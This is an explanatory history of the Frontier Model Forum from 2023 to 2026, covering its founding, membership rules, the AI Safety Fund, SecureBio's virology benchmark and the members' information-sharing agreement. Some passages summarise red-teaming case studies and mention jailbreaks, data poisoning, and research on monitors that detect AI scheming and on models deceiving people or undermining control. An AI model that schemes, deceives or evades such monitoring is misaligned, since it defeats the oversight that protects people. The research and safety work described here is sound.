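# The Founding of the Frontier Model Forum in 2023

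## The launch in July 2023: what the four companies announced

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation through which companies that build the most capable AI models work together on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, and its member companies fund it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI can currently do, such as the ones that power ChatGPT and Claude.

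The Forum is an example of industry self-governance, in which companies set and apply their own rules with no legal duty to do either. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, classes it as self-regulation in this sense. Technology companies had tried this approach before. In *AI companies form new safety body, while Congress plays catch up*, their Washington Post report on the launch, Zakrzewski and Tiku pointed to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which social media companies share information about terrorist threats, and to Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta funds to weigh in on hard content decisions. Such bodies can start work long before a legislature acts, and they draw on knowledge that few people outside the companies have, but the companies remain free to leave.

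### Spring and summer 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Within months, many prominent technologists and academics were calling on companies to pause some AI development, and on governments to step in if they refused, according to NBC News' *OpenAI CEO embraces government regulation in Senate hearing*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators on 16 May 2023 that government intervention would be "critical". Cheddar reported that he proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". The law firm Pillsbury noted that senators of both parties supported a federal AI agency. By early June, Altman was describing a narrower request. Zakrzewski and Tiku reported that he told an audience in Jordan that OpenAI did not want regulation of current models, only of some future model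 with the power "of all human civilization".

Congress was not close to passing anything. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, spent the summer arranging briefings on the basics of the industry and planned nine more panels from September, according to Fung (2023), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announce industry group*. The White House turned to voluntary promises instead. It had called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, and on 21 July it announced commitments from those four companies and from Amazon, Inflection and Meta. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy of the White House fact sheet, lists eight of them. The companies agreed to:

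- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts;
- share information about risks with each other, governments and researchers;
- protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model;
- make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content;
- report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on societal risks such as bias;
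- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The Forum grew out of the second commitment. In the full text, which OpenAI published, the companies agreed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared safety standards. They intended all eight commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect.

Five days later four of the seven companies launched such a body. The founders had probably been planning it while they negotiated the pledge, since five days is very little time to design an organisation. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research centre GovAI, Ee and O'Brien thought the Forum lent weight to the commitments but noted that Amazon, Meta and Inflection were missing from it. The day before the launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had testified at another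 Senate hearing that within two to three years AI might help malicious people without specialist knowledge build working biological weapons.

### Four aims and a first year's work

The joint announcement, which Anthropic (2023) and the other founders each published, is a short document. In it the companies gave the Forum four aims:

1. To advance AI safety research, and so make possible independent, standardised evaluations, meaning structured tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves.
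2. To identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models, and to help the public understand the technology.
3. To share knowledge about trust and safety risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies.
4. To support applications of AI to large social problems.

The examples in the fourth aim (climate change, early cancer detection, cyber threats) repeat the eighth White House commitment almost word for word, which suggests that the drafters had that text in front of them. The founders left this aim out of their plan for the coming year, and the Frontier Model Forum later replaced it with information sharing in the list of objectives on its website.

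The plan for the year had three work areas. In the first, best practices, the Forum would promote knowledge sharing among industry, governments, civil society and academia, focusing on safety standards.

The second was safety research. The Forum would identify the most important open questions and coordinate work on them, and the companies named six topics:

- *Adversarial robustness*: how well a model withstands inputs that someone has designed to make it fail or misbehave.
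- *Mechanistic interpretability*: working out, from the computations inside a neural network, how it arrives at its outputs.
- *Scalable oversight*: ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex, or too plentiful, to check directly.
- *Independent research access*: letting researchers outside the companies study the models.
- *Emergent behaviours*: abilities or tendencies that appear as models grow, without anyone having planned them.
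- *Anomaly detection*: noticing when a system, or what people feed into it, departs from the normal pattern.

Five of these are scientific problems, while independent access mostly requires permission, which each company could grant at any time. The founders did not say they would. The first concrete product of the research area was to be a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks for frontier AI (benchmarks are standard tests for comparing models).

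The third area was information sharing. The Forum would set up "trusted, secure mechanisms" for companies, governments and others to tell each other about risks. It would follow the practice of responsible disclosure in cybersecurity, where a person who finds a flaw typically reports it privately to the maker and withholds the details until a fix is ready. Rival companies that exchange information can risk breaching competition law, and Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement might ease researchers' worries about this.

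### Who could join

To join the Forum, a company had to develop and deploy frontier models as the Forum defined them, show a strong commitment to their safety through both technical and institutional means, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work, for instance by taking part in joint projects.

The first criterion required members to develop and deploy frontier models, which the companies defined as large-scale machine-learning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition excluded every model already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2023. A new model would qualify only until its release, when it would become one of the existing models. On this reading, no company could meet the criterion for longer than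 a moment, and the founders did not meet it on the day they announced it.

A more charitable reading takes "currently" to mean July 2023, so that a company could qualify once it had released a model better than GPT-4. But none had done so at the launch, and this fixed threshold would fall further behind the most advanced models every year.

The wording does not work as a membership test because it would exclude the founders, which they plainly did not intend. It probably came from the White House commitments, which, where they mentioned particular models, applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. That threshold makes sense in the commitments because it spares a company from applying new testing duties to products it has already released. It also fits what Altman had been telling audiences about regulating future models and leaving current ones alone.

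Others soon set the threshold differently. In September the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) set it at each company's own most advanced model, so a firm behind the leaders still had duties when it improved on its own best. For its November summit, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) described frontier models as ones that "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's best, and adding "match or" removes the difficulty. The Forum itself later adopted a looser test. Its *Our mission* page says a model qualifies if it outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

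A deeper disagreement concerned whether to define the frontier by capability at all. That same July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier models by danger, as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. This definition reflects the reason for caring about such models, and it could cover a dangerous model that trails the leaders. They acknowledged that it requires someone to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Some of the co-authors preferred to define frontier development as work that pushes at the limits of capability, which is closer to the Forum's approach and easier to apply.

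The other two criteria were matters of judgement, and the companies did not say who would judge, which in effect left admission to the founders. Meta, which had just made its Llama 2 model freely available, was not among them. Asked about its absence, an OpenAI spokeswoman told Zakrzewski and Tiku that this was only "an initial launch" and that other companies were welcome.

### The case the founders made

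Each founding company supplied a statement from a senior figure, and none of the four mentioned legislation. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, spoke of sharing technical expertise and said that companies would have to work together for AI to benefit everyone. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that AI's makers have a responsibility to ensure that it "is safe, secure, and remains under human ...". Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said that advanced AI needed "oversight and governance". She argued that it was urgent for the companies with the most powerful models to agree on safety practices, and that the Forum could act quickly. Amodei, speaking for Anthropic, expected the Forum to play a vital role in coordinating best practices and sharing research.

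The founders also had to explain why another such body was needed. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded in 2016 by a group that included Google and Microsoft, already developed best practices for the responsible use of AI, and MLCommons, an engineering consortium, produced benchmarks. The companies praised both and said that the Forum would "explore ways to collaborate with and support" them. They distinguished the Forum by its scope, since it would deal only with the most advanced models and admit only the companies that made them.

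The companies offered to "support and feed into" existing work by governments. They named the G7's Hiroshima process, in which the large industrial democracies were seeking shared principles for governing AI under Japan's leadership; work on AI risks and standards at the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation; and the US-EU Trade and Technology Council. They did not say how the Forum's work would reach any of these, and Ee and O'Brien listed the Forum's relationship with the Hiroshima process and the Partnership on AI among the things to watch.

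### What the companies promised, and what they left out

Apart from its general aims, the announcement contains a handful of promises definite enough to check.

| Promise | Detail in the announcement | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory Board | To help guide strategy and priorities, with members of diverse backgrounds and perspectives | "Over the coming months" |
| Charter | No detail | No separate date |
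| Executive board | To lead the work, together with a working group | No separate date |
| Funding | No amount and no split between the companies | No separate date |
| Consultation with civil society and governments | On the design of the Forum and on ways to collaborate | "In the coming weeks" |
| Public library of evaluations and benchmarks | A strong initial focus of the research work | Within the first year's plan |
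| Secure mechanisms for sharing information | To link companies, governments and other relevant parties | Within the first year's plan |

The Advisory Board and the consultation matter most for outsiders, because they were the only two ways for people outside the companies to have a say in the Forum itself. But the board would only "help guide" strategy, not decide it, and the companies said only that they "plan to consult". On its own website, the Frontier Model Forum repeated the promise to consult, but about its work and no longer about its design.

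The companies announced no binding rules for members, no penalties for reckless behavior, no deadlines, no outside inspections and no way to expel a company. They also did not promise to hold back a model that failed a safety test. The closest they came was the aim of enabling "independent, standardized evaluations", but no company agreed to submit its models to one. The White House commitments went further on testing, since their signatories had agreed to test major new models and publish the results. The founders did not require Forum members to sign those commitments.

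*Frontier AI Regulation* is a useful benchmark for the Forum's plan because its co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though none of them spoke for an employer. Anderljung and colleagues held that regulation of frontier AI needs at least three things: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a means of making developers comply. The Forum's plan covered part of the first and offered a voluntary version of the second. It included no equivalent of the third, for which the paper considered fines and licences, much as Altman had in May. Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation "an important first step" and thought that voluntary schemes could build the expertise and institutions that formal regulation later relies on, but they judged self-regulation unlikely to give enough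 protection by itself. Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a similar point about the White House commitments. In remarks that CNAS (2023) published, he said that getting beyond nonbinding statements would take an act of Congress and international agreement.

The announcement also named no director and no budget. In October, the founders appointed Chris Meserole as director. Anderljung and colleagues had thanked him, among others, for feedback on their paper.

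## The first director and the AI Safety Fund

On 25 October 2023 the founding companies announced Meserole's appointment, together with a research fund and the Forum's first technical paper. The UK's AI Safety Summit was due to open at Bletchley Park a week later, and Reuters (2023) reported the news in the context of the summit. The companies' joint statement, which OpenAI published as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), does not mention the summit. But the companies probably chose the date with it in mind, since the announcement gave them a director and a research budget to point to when governments met to discuss the risks.

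Meserole, a specialist in the governance and safety of new technologies, came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he had directed the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative. The founders made him responsible for the four aims they had set out in July but did not say what power he would have over the member companies. They had not yet formed the Advisory Board and said, as they had in July, that they would do so "over the coming months".

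### A shared definition of red teaming

By 2023 people often recommended red teaming as a way to make AI safer, without agreeing on what it meant. In cybersecurity the term refers to imitating a realistic attack on a system in order to find its weak points. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) widened it for AI to any structured process of probing a system for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to its infrastructure. On this definition testers can look for what a model is able to do as well as for ways to break it, and they can examine the data and software around the model too. Each founding company supplied a case study:

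- *Microsoft* tested GPT-4 before building it into Bing Chat. More than 20 specialists in law, policy, security and other fields probed the raw model. Later more than 50 tested the product in weekly rounds, with its safeguards in place, and still found new risks.
- *OpenAI* began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, and 41 of them tested early versions of GPT-4.
- *Google DeepMind* automated the work. One language model wrote some 500,000 questions for a chatbot version of Gopher, an older model, and a scoring program picked out the harmful replies.
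- *Anthropic* spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, who tried to get dangerous help out of its model. It concluded that, without safeguards, models might speed up the misuse of biology within two to three years, much as Amodei had told the Senate in July.

The four red teaming exercises differ in who did the testing, what they were looking for and how long they took, and the paper's definition is loose enough to fit them all. The paper therefore settled some vocabulary but set no minimum that a company would have to meet. In its own contribution, Anthropic called red teaming "presently more art than science" and hoped for a repeatable process that would make different models comparable. The vocabulary did spread, and Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, cited the paper in its *Red teaming for GenAI harms*.

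The companies also said they were developing the disclosure process planned in July, which would cover vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities and ways to reduce the danger. Some of them had already made such discoveries related to national security, and they offered their joint research on these as a case study. They gave no date for the process. Members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, 17 months after this announcement.

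### How the companies designed the fund

The AI Safety Fund was the most expensive item in the announcement. Its donors were the four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Their contributions came to "over $10 million". The companies did not say how much each donor was giving, and they noted in a footnote that the Packard Foundation had not yet formally committed its share. They expected other partners to contribute. Two years later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed the same donors, except that Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, had replaced Schmidt. It did not list Amazon or Meta, which had joined the Forum by then.

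The companies argued that AI capabilities had advanced quickly and that academic safety research needed to catch up. The fund would support independent researchers at universities, research institutes and start-ups anywhere in the world. Its main purpose was to develop new evaluations and red-teaming techniques for potentially dangerous capabilities.

The companies also called the fund an important part of fulfilling their White House commitment to make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws in their systems. The connection is rather loose, because a grant pays for a researcher's time, but testing a model also requires access to it, and the companies did not promise access with the money. When the grants began in April 2024, the fund limited them to research on models that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round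 of research grants*. Grantees therefore could not use the money to examine a model before its developer had decided whether to release it, but they could build tests for developers to run later on unreleased models.

The founders chose the Meridian Institute to administer the fund. Meridian was a non-profit consultancy that had worked since 1997 on problems such as climate, food systems and public health. An advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience would support it. Company experts know which tests their colleagues would find useful, but they would also be advising on proposals to study their employers' products. The companies did not say how many seats they would have on the committee, or whether Meridian could overrule it.

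### Where the money went

The companies had promised a call for proposals within a few months, but the first round of grants went to "solicited grantees", researchers whom the fund had invited. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* records that the round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety evaluations, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Inviting applicants saves time, but it favours groups that the organisers already know.

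Open calls followed in late 2024 on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Applications closed in January 2025, according to an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, and the Forum announced the awards on 11 December that year. The eleven-month wait was long for this field; Anthropic released both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 during it.

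In its second round, the fund chose 11 recipients from over 100 proposals and gave them more than $5.2 million. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, received money for monitors that try to detect, without looking inside the model, whether an AI system is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own aims. The California Institute of Technology is working on detecting biological threats that use protein mimics. Researchers at Morgan State University are comparing how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. A group at the University of Illinois is studying the cyber risks of agents that can operate a computer. A University of Toronto project is about the role of sanctions in regulating groups of interacting language models. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, which had received first-round grants for biological benchmarks, were funded again.

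The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million. In its annual report, however, the Forum said it had allocated more than $10 million through its work with the fund. It put the fund's size at $12 million, which is consistent with the "$10 million+" on its current *AI Safety Fund* page. The gap of roughly $0.8 million between grants and allocations could be Meridian's costs, money set aside for later projects, or spending outside the two rounds, since the Forum also mentions "direct funding to grantees". The annual report has no breakdown that would explain the gap.

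The amount left in the fund depends on which fundraising figure is right. If the fund raised $12 million, up to $2.8 million remained after the second round, less running costs. If it raised only a little over $10 million, less than $1 million may be left. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety research.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

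The fund's best-documented product is the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics. SecureBio wanted to know how much AI models could help someone doing practical work with viruses. Many existing benchmarks tested the kind of facts that students learn for exams, but much of laboratory work consists of finding out why an experiment has failed, which scientists learn largely from practice and from each other. Each question in the test describes an experiment that has gone wrong, usually with a picture, and the test-taker has to find the cause or choose the next step. The test concentrates on dual-use methods, which can serve vaccine research but also people who want to cause harm. SecureBio left out material that it judged too hazardous.

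SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the organisation built the test. SecureBio recruited virologists with an average of almost six years of research experience, and 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image.

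Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio had matched to their areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the original 2025 results, scored 43.8% on the whole test and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered.

The experts may have scored low because, as SecureBio pointed out, each correct answer represents the consensus of several virologists, which any one of them may miss, whereas a model has learned from the writings of many. The scoring may also have lowered their result, since test-takers must pick every correct answer in SecureBio's multiple-response tests. A score of 22.1% therefore does not mean that virologists get four out of five laboratory problems wrong.

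Newer models have increased their lead over virologists. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that it beat every virologist who had taken the test, which only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's next model scored slightly higher, setting a record for SecureBio's tests.

| Test-taker | Score | Share of virologists outperformed |
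|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own areas | 22.1% (average) | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% | All |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | About 54% | All |

Scores have risen by only about ten points since o3. Some of the points that models still miss may be due to a problem with the test, since SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key.

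A high score shows that a model gives good advice about failed experiments, but not that a beginner could follow the advice and succeed. SecureBio stressed that the test does not measure danger directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, from June 2025, described a laboratory study aimed at this gap, which the Forum was funding with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. One group of novices would attempt a multi-step biological procedure with the help of an AI model, and another group would attempt it with only the internet.

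Developers did take up the test. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research group Epoch AI counted it among the three most common public benchmarks for biological risk, and the only one on which models were not yet close to the maximum. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, quoted in *Biological weapons development*, a TakeOverBench page that tracks dangerous capabilities, major labs share the test through the Forum. The test was still in use in November 2026, when Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gave a result for the text-only part. This sharing roughly matches the library of evaluations the founders promised, but that library was to be public, while SecureBio's questions are open only to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers in the field, a sensible restriction given the subject.

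### Independence and scale

The companies that paid for the fund also make the models that its grantees study, and Meridian's role was to act as an intermediary between the companies and the grantees. On 12 May 2025, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing because of a financial crisis, which it blamed partly on changes in US policy. The Forum, which dates this announcement to June, took over management of the fund. All six board members listed in the Forum's annual report work for member companies, so employees of AI companies oversee the organisation that manages grants for independent research on those companies' models.

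On its old website, the AI Safety Fund presented the change as a gain because of the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers". This is a fair argument for benchmarks, which do little good unless developers run them. The same closeness is a drawback for research that might embarrass the developers. SecureBio did publish unflattering results, which showed that the donors' models were better than most virologists at a potentially dangerous skill. But it had won that grant while Meridian ran the fund, so its example is weak evidence about the present arrangement.

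Applications for the second round closed under Meridian, and the Forum made the awards after the handover. The Forum described the selection only as "a rigorous review process" and did not mention the advisory committee. None of the 11 project titles concerns whether AI companies keep their safety promises. That follows from the fund's technical remit, but it means the companies are paying for much less scrutiny of their own conduct than of their models.

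The fund is also small. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, runs on a $36 million grant. A closer comparison is the Alignment Project, a fund for research into making AI systems behave as people intend, which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, launched in 2025. *The Alignment Project* (UK AI Security Institute) reports that the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects. GovConExec, a news site about government contracting, put that sum at more than $36.3 million, about four times what the AI Safety Fund awarded in two rounds. The totals differ mainly because the Alignment Project supports many more projects; its average grant is about $600,000, compared with about $400,000 for the AI Safety Fund.

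Alongside public funders, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI contribute to the Alignment Project. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's share at £5.6 million. At the same exchange rate that is about $7.5 million, or four fifths of everything the AI Safety Fund had awarded from all its donors. OpenAI could evidently afford to give far more to outside research than it had been asked to give the Forum's fund. The two programmes differ in who runs them. A government institute manages the Alignment Project, with a published advisory board on which academics hold most of the seats and Google DeepMind has one. Government backing has not guaranteed further rounds. In February 2026 ministers expected a second round that summer, but the institute now considers a similar programme in 2026 unlikely.

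## How the Forum developed from 2024 to 2026

### Six members

For almost ten months after the launch, the Forum had only its four founders as members. On 20 May 2024 it announced that Amazon and Meta were joining. Both had signed the White House commitments the previous summer, so Inflection was now the only one of the seven original signatories outside the Forum. Meta let anyone download its Llama models, whereas the founders sold access to their best ones. A developer cannot withdraw or repair a model once other people have copies.

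Two years later, Meserole (2026) listed the same six members in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. The Forum has announced no change since. All six are American, so the Forum does not include Mistral in France or any Chinese developer.

The Forum has made its entry conditions more specific than they were in 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, as it stood in June 2025, a company must:

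- show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale;
- acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks;
- show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that a review may delay or suspend a release;
- show that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties and independent studies of AI's effects on society;
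- take part in the Forum's work and help to pay for it for at least three years.

The condition on safety reviews goes beyond the launch announcement, in which the founders did not promise to hold back any model. But a company can meet the condition by having a process that could stop a release, and the Forum does not specify which findings should stop one. Anyone can read a member's published guidelines, but the rest of the evidence goes to the Forum, and outsiders have to trust its judgement. The conditions include no later checks on members and no procedure for expelling them.

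### Which models count as frontier models

By September 2024 the Forum had also adopted its looser definition of a frontier model, as one that outperforms every other model widely deployed for at least 12 months. To see how this differs from the 2023 definition, imagine that a company releases a model called Alder today, and that a single score sums up how capable each model is:

| Invented model | Time since wide release | Score |
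|---|---|---|
| Cedar, the best of the older models | 18 months | 70 |
| Birch, the best model on the market | 3 months | 90 |
| Alder | New | 80 |

Under the 2023 definition, Alder is not a frontier model, because Birch is better. Under the current definition, Birch does not count until it has been out for a year, and it came out only three months ago. Alder therefore qualifies for now, because it is better than Cedar, the only model it has to beat. In nine months Birch will count, and Alder will stop qualifying even though it has not changed. A company that wants to keep a qualifying model therefore has to keep improving, but it can stay about a year behind the leader.

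The Frontier Model Forum says it deliberately made the definition broad to include more organisations that could contribute to its work. A model can qualify on ordinary performance benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities, but the Forum does not specify which ones, so the definition leaves much to judgement. A company may not need a qualifying model to join, because membership requires only the expertise and resources to develop or deploy one.

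### Legal form, money and board

The Forum has 501(c)(6) status, the US tax category for business associations such as chambers of commerce. These associations normally exist to promote an industry's common interests. The Forum says its purpose is to provide public benefits related to AI safety and security, and it has a policy against lobbying.

The Frontier Model Forum is funded by its members' fees, and it reported operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. That 50% increase matches the growth in membership when Amazon and Meta joined, which would fit a fee of roughly $500,000 per company, though the Forum does not give the amount. In those two years, between 55% and 61% of its spending went to programmes and most of the rest to administration. The revenue figures evidently exclude the AI Safety Fund's grants, since the second round alone came to more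 than $5.2 million. On this budget the Forum can bring experts together and write guidance, but it could hardly test its members' models itself.

The founders had promised an executive board, and the Forum now has an operating board on which each member company has one representative. Four of the six people in the latest annual report work in policy or public affairs:

| Company | Representative's position |
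|---|---|
| Amazon | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Head of global affairs |
| Google DeepMind | Senior director and head of frontier policy and public affairs |
| Meta | Director of AI policy and governance |
| Microsoft | Vice president and chief responsible AI officer |
| OpenAI | Head of national security policy |

Policy staff are well placed to work out what rival companies will agree to. Technical specialists contribute through working groups instead. In one group, biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies discuss threats, tests and safeguards. Outsiders can therefore influence the Forum's guidance, but none sits on its board.

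In 2023 the founders twice promised an Advisory Board. In September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum still wrote on its website that its work "will also be informed by a global advisory board" of leaders from across the AI field. Two years later that sentence was no longer on the page, and there is no public record that the board ever existed.

### From four aims to three mandates

By August 2024 the Frontier Model Forum described its mission as identifying best practices, supporting scientific research and making it easier to share information. It no longer listed the founders' fourth aim, supporting socially useful applications. The Forum has since added support for standards to its first mandate, although three of its members are planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

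The Forum has also narrowed the range of risks it addresses. It now concentrates on large-scale threats to public safety and security, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyberattacks. Its workstreams cover biology, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and companies' policies for managing severe risks.

This focus is defensible. An organisation with $3 million a year cannot cover everything, and rival companies probably find it easier to cooperate against bioterrorism than on questions where their products and politics differ. But the Forum has no workstream on bias, jobs or political manipulation, even though members must acknowledge risks to society to join.

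The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, which runs to July 2026, lists no title on mechanistic interpretability or scalable oversight, both of which were on the research agenda of July 2023. The closest is a January 2026 brief on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The companies may well be doing this research on their own, but they had said the Forum would coordinate it.

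### The information-sharing agreement

On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks, 20 months after the founders had promised secure ways of doing so. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the Forum had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. The Forum had also tried the idea on a small scale. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), the Forum helped to notify researchers at the other companies. It did the same with OpenAI's reports on threats.

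The agreement covers three categories of information:

- *Vulnerabilities*: flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data that a model learns from.
- *Threats*: attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. Members can share who might be responsible, which methods they use and what signs they leave.
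- *Capabilities of concern*: abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as helping to develop CBRN weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

If one company discovers a prompt that makes its model help with an attack on a power grid, it can share the prompt through the Forum so that other companies can test their own models and fix them if the prompt works there too. The agreement limits how they may use this information. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a Forum brief from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, including designing evaluations, improving safeguards and training models to close known safety gaps. A company may not use what it learns from a rival's warning to improve its products in other ways, which ought to make rivals more willing to share.

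Members have no duty to share anything. In the same brief, the Forum distinguishes its agreement from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger such legal duties, which is plausible. But because sharing is voluntary, a member could have a serious incident and tell nobody through the Forum without breaking the agreement.

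The Forum first reported on the results in February 2026, in its *Progress Update*. It said that members had exchanged the agreed kinds of information, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also said that it had drawn on the agreement to write guidance and assemble test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests that might come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May it added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

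Outsiders cannot verify any of this. The Forum did not disclose how many exchanges took place, how quickly warnings reached members, or whether all six companies contributed information or some only received it. It also did not describe any flaw that a member had fixed after a warning. Much of the secrecy is sensible, because a published jailbreak would help attackers. But the Forum could, at little risk, release yearly totals for each category and the typical time between a discovery and a warning.

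Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) is the best outside evidence that members use the agreement. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, and it is adversarial when a developer does it on a large scale and against the terms of service. As Meserole told Congress, the copy gains the stronger model's capabilities without its safeguards, so there is a safety reason to prevent it.

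The commercial reason is equally strong, since distillation helps competitors catch up. The Bloomberg story is therefore good evidence that members cooperate when doing so serves both their business and public safety. It is much weaker evidence that a company would warn its rivals about a dangerous capability in its own unreleased model, since the warning could embarrass the company or reveal how far ahead it was.

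The agreement also covers only part of the mechanism the founders promised, which was meant to link companies, governments and other relevant parties. So far the Forum has described sharing only among its members. In February 2026 it said it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to set up channels with governments as needed. By May it was still working on the expansion and exploring how to include governments. Meserole told Congress in June that many developers already had their own voluntary channels to the US government, including one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works with companies on AI testing. He advised strengthening these channels before building new institutions.

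Including other developers would matter because a jailbreak that six companies have blocked may still work on everyone else's models. It would also be harder to manage, since each new participant could leak sensitive information.

### What the Forum has published

By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Its list of publications does not include the promised public library of evaluations. Two taxonomies from December 2024 classify the kinds of tests developers use but do not include the tests themselves. Since then the Forum has said it wants to share some tools and resources privately because they are too sensitive to release.

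Its most substantial publications are about frontier AI frameworks, company policies that tie safeguards to capability levels. Anthropic had adopted such a policy in September 2023, before the Forum had a director, and other developers followed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the common pattern:

1. The company identifies the most serious risks.
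2. For each risk, it sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards.
3. It tests whether its models have reached the threshold.
4. If a model has reached it and could enable serious harm, the company adds safeguards.

For biological weapons, a company might set the threshold at a model that can guide a beginner through making one. If a new model reached that level, the company could block dangerous requests with filters and better protect the model's weights from theft. By February 2026 every member of the Forum had published a framework.

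Between April and August 2025, the Forum published four reports on putting these frameworks into practice, covering capability tests, thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessments. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that tests vary widely in cost and strength of evidence, so a company chooses among them partly based on its resources and the capabilities it expects the model to have. Most tests concern CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI research. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people or undermine their control over it.

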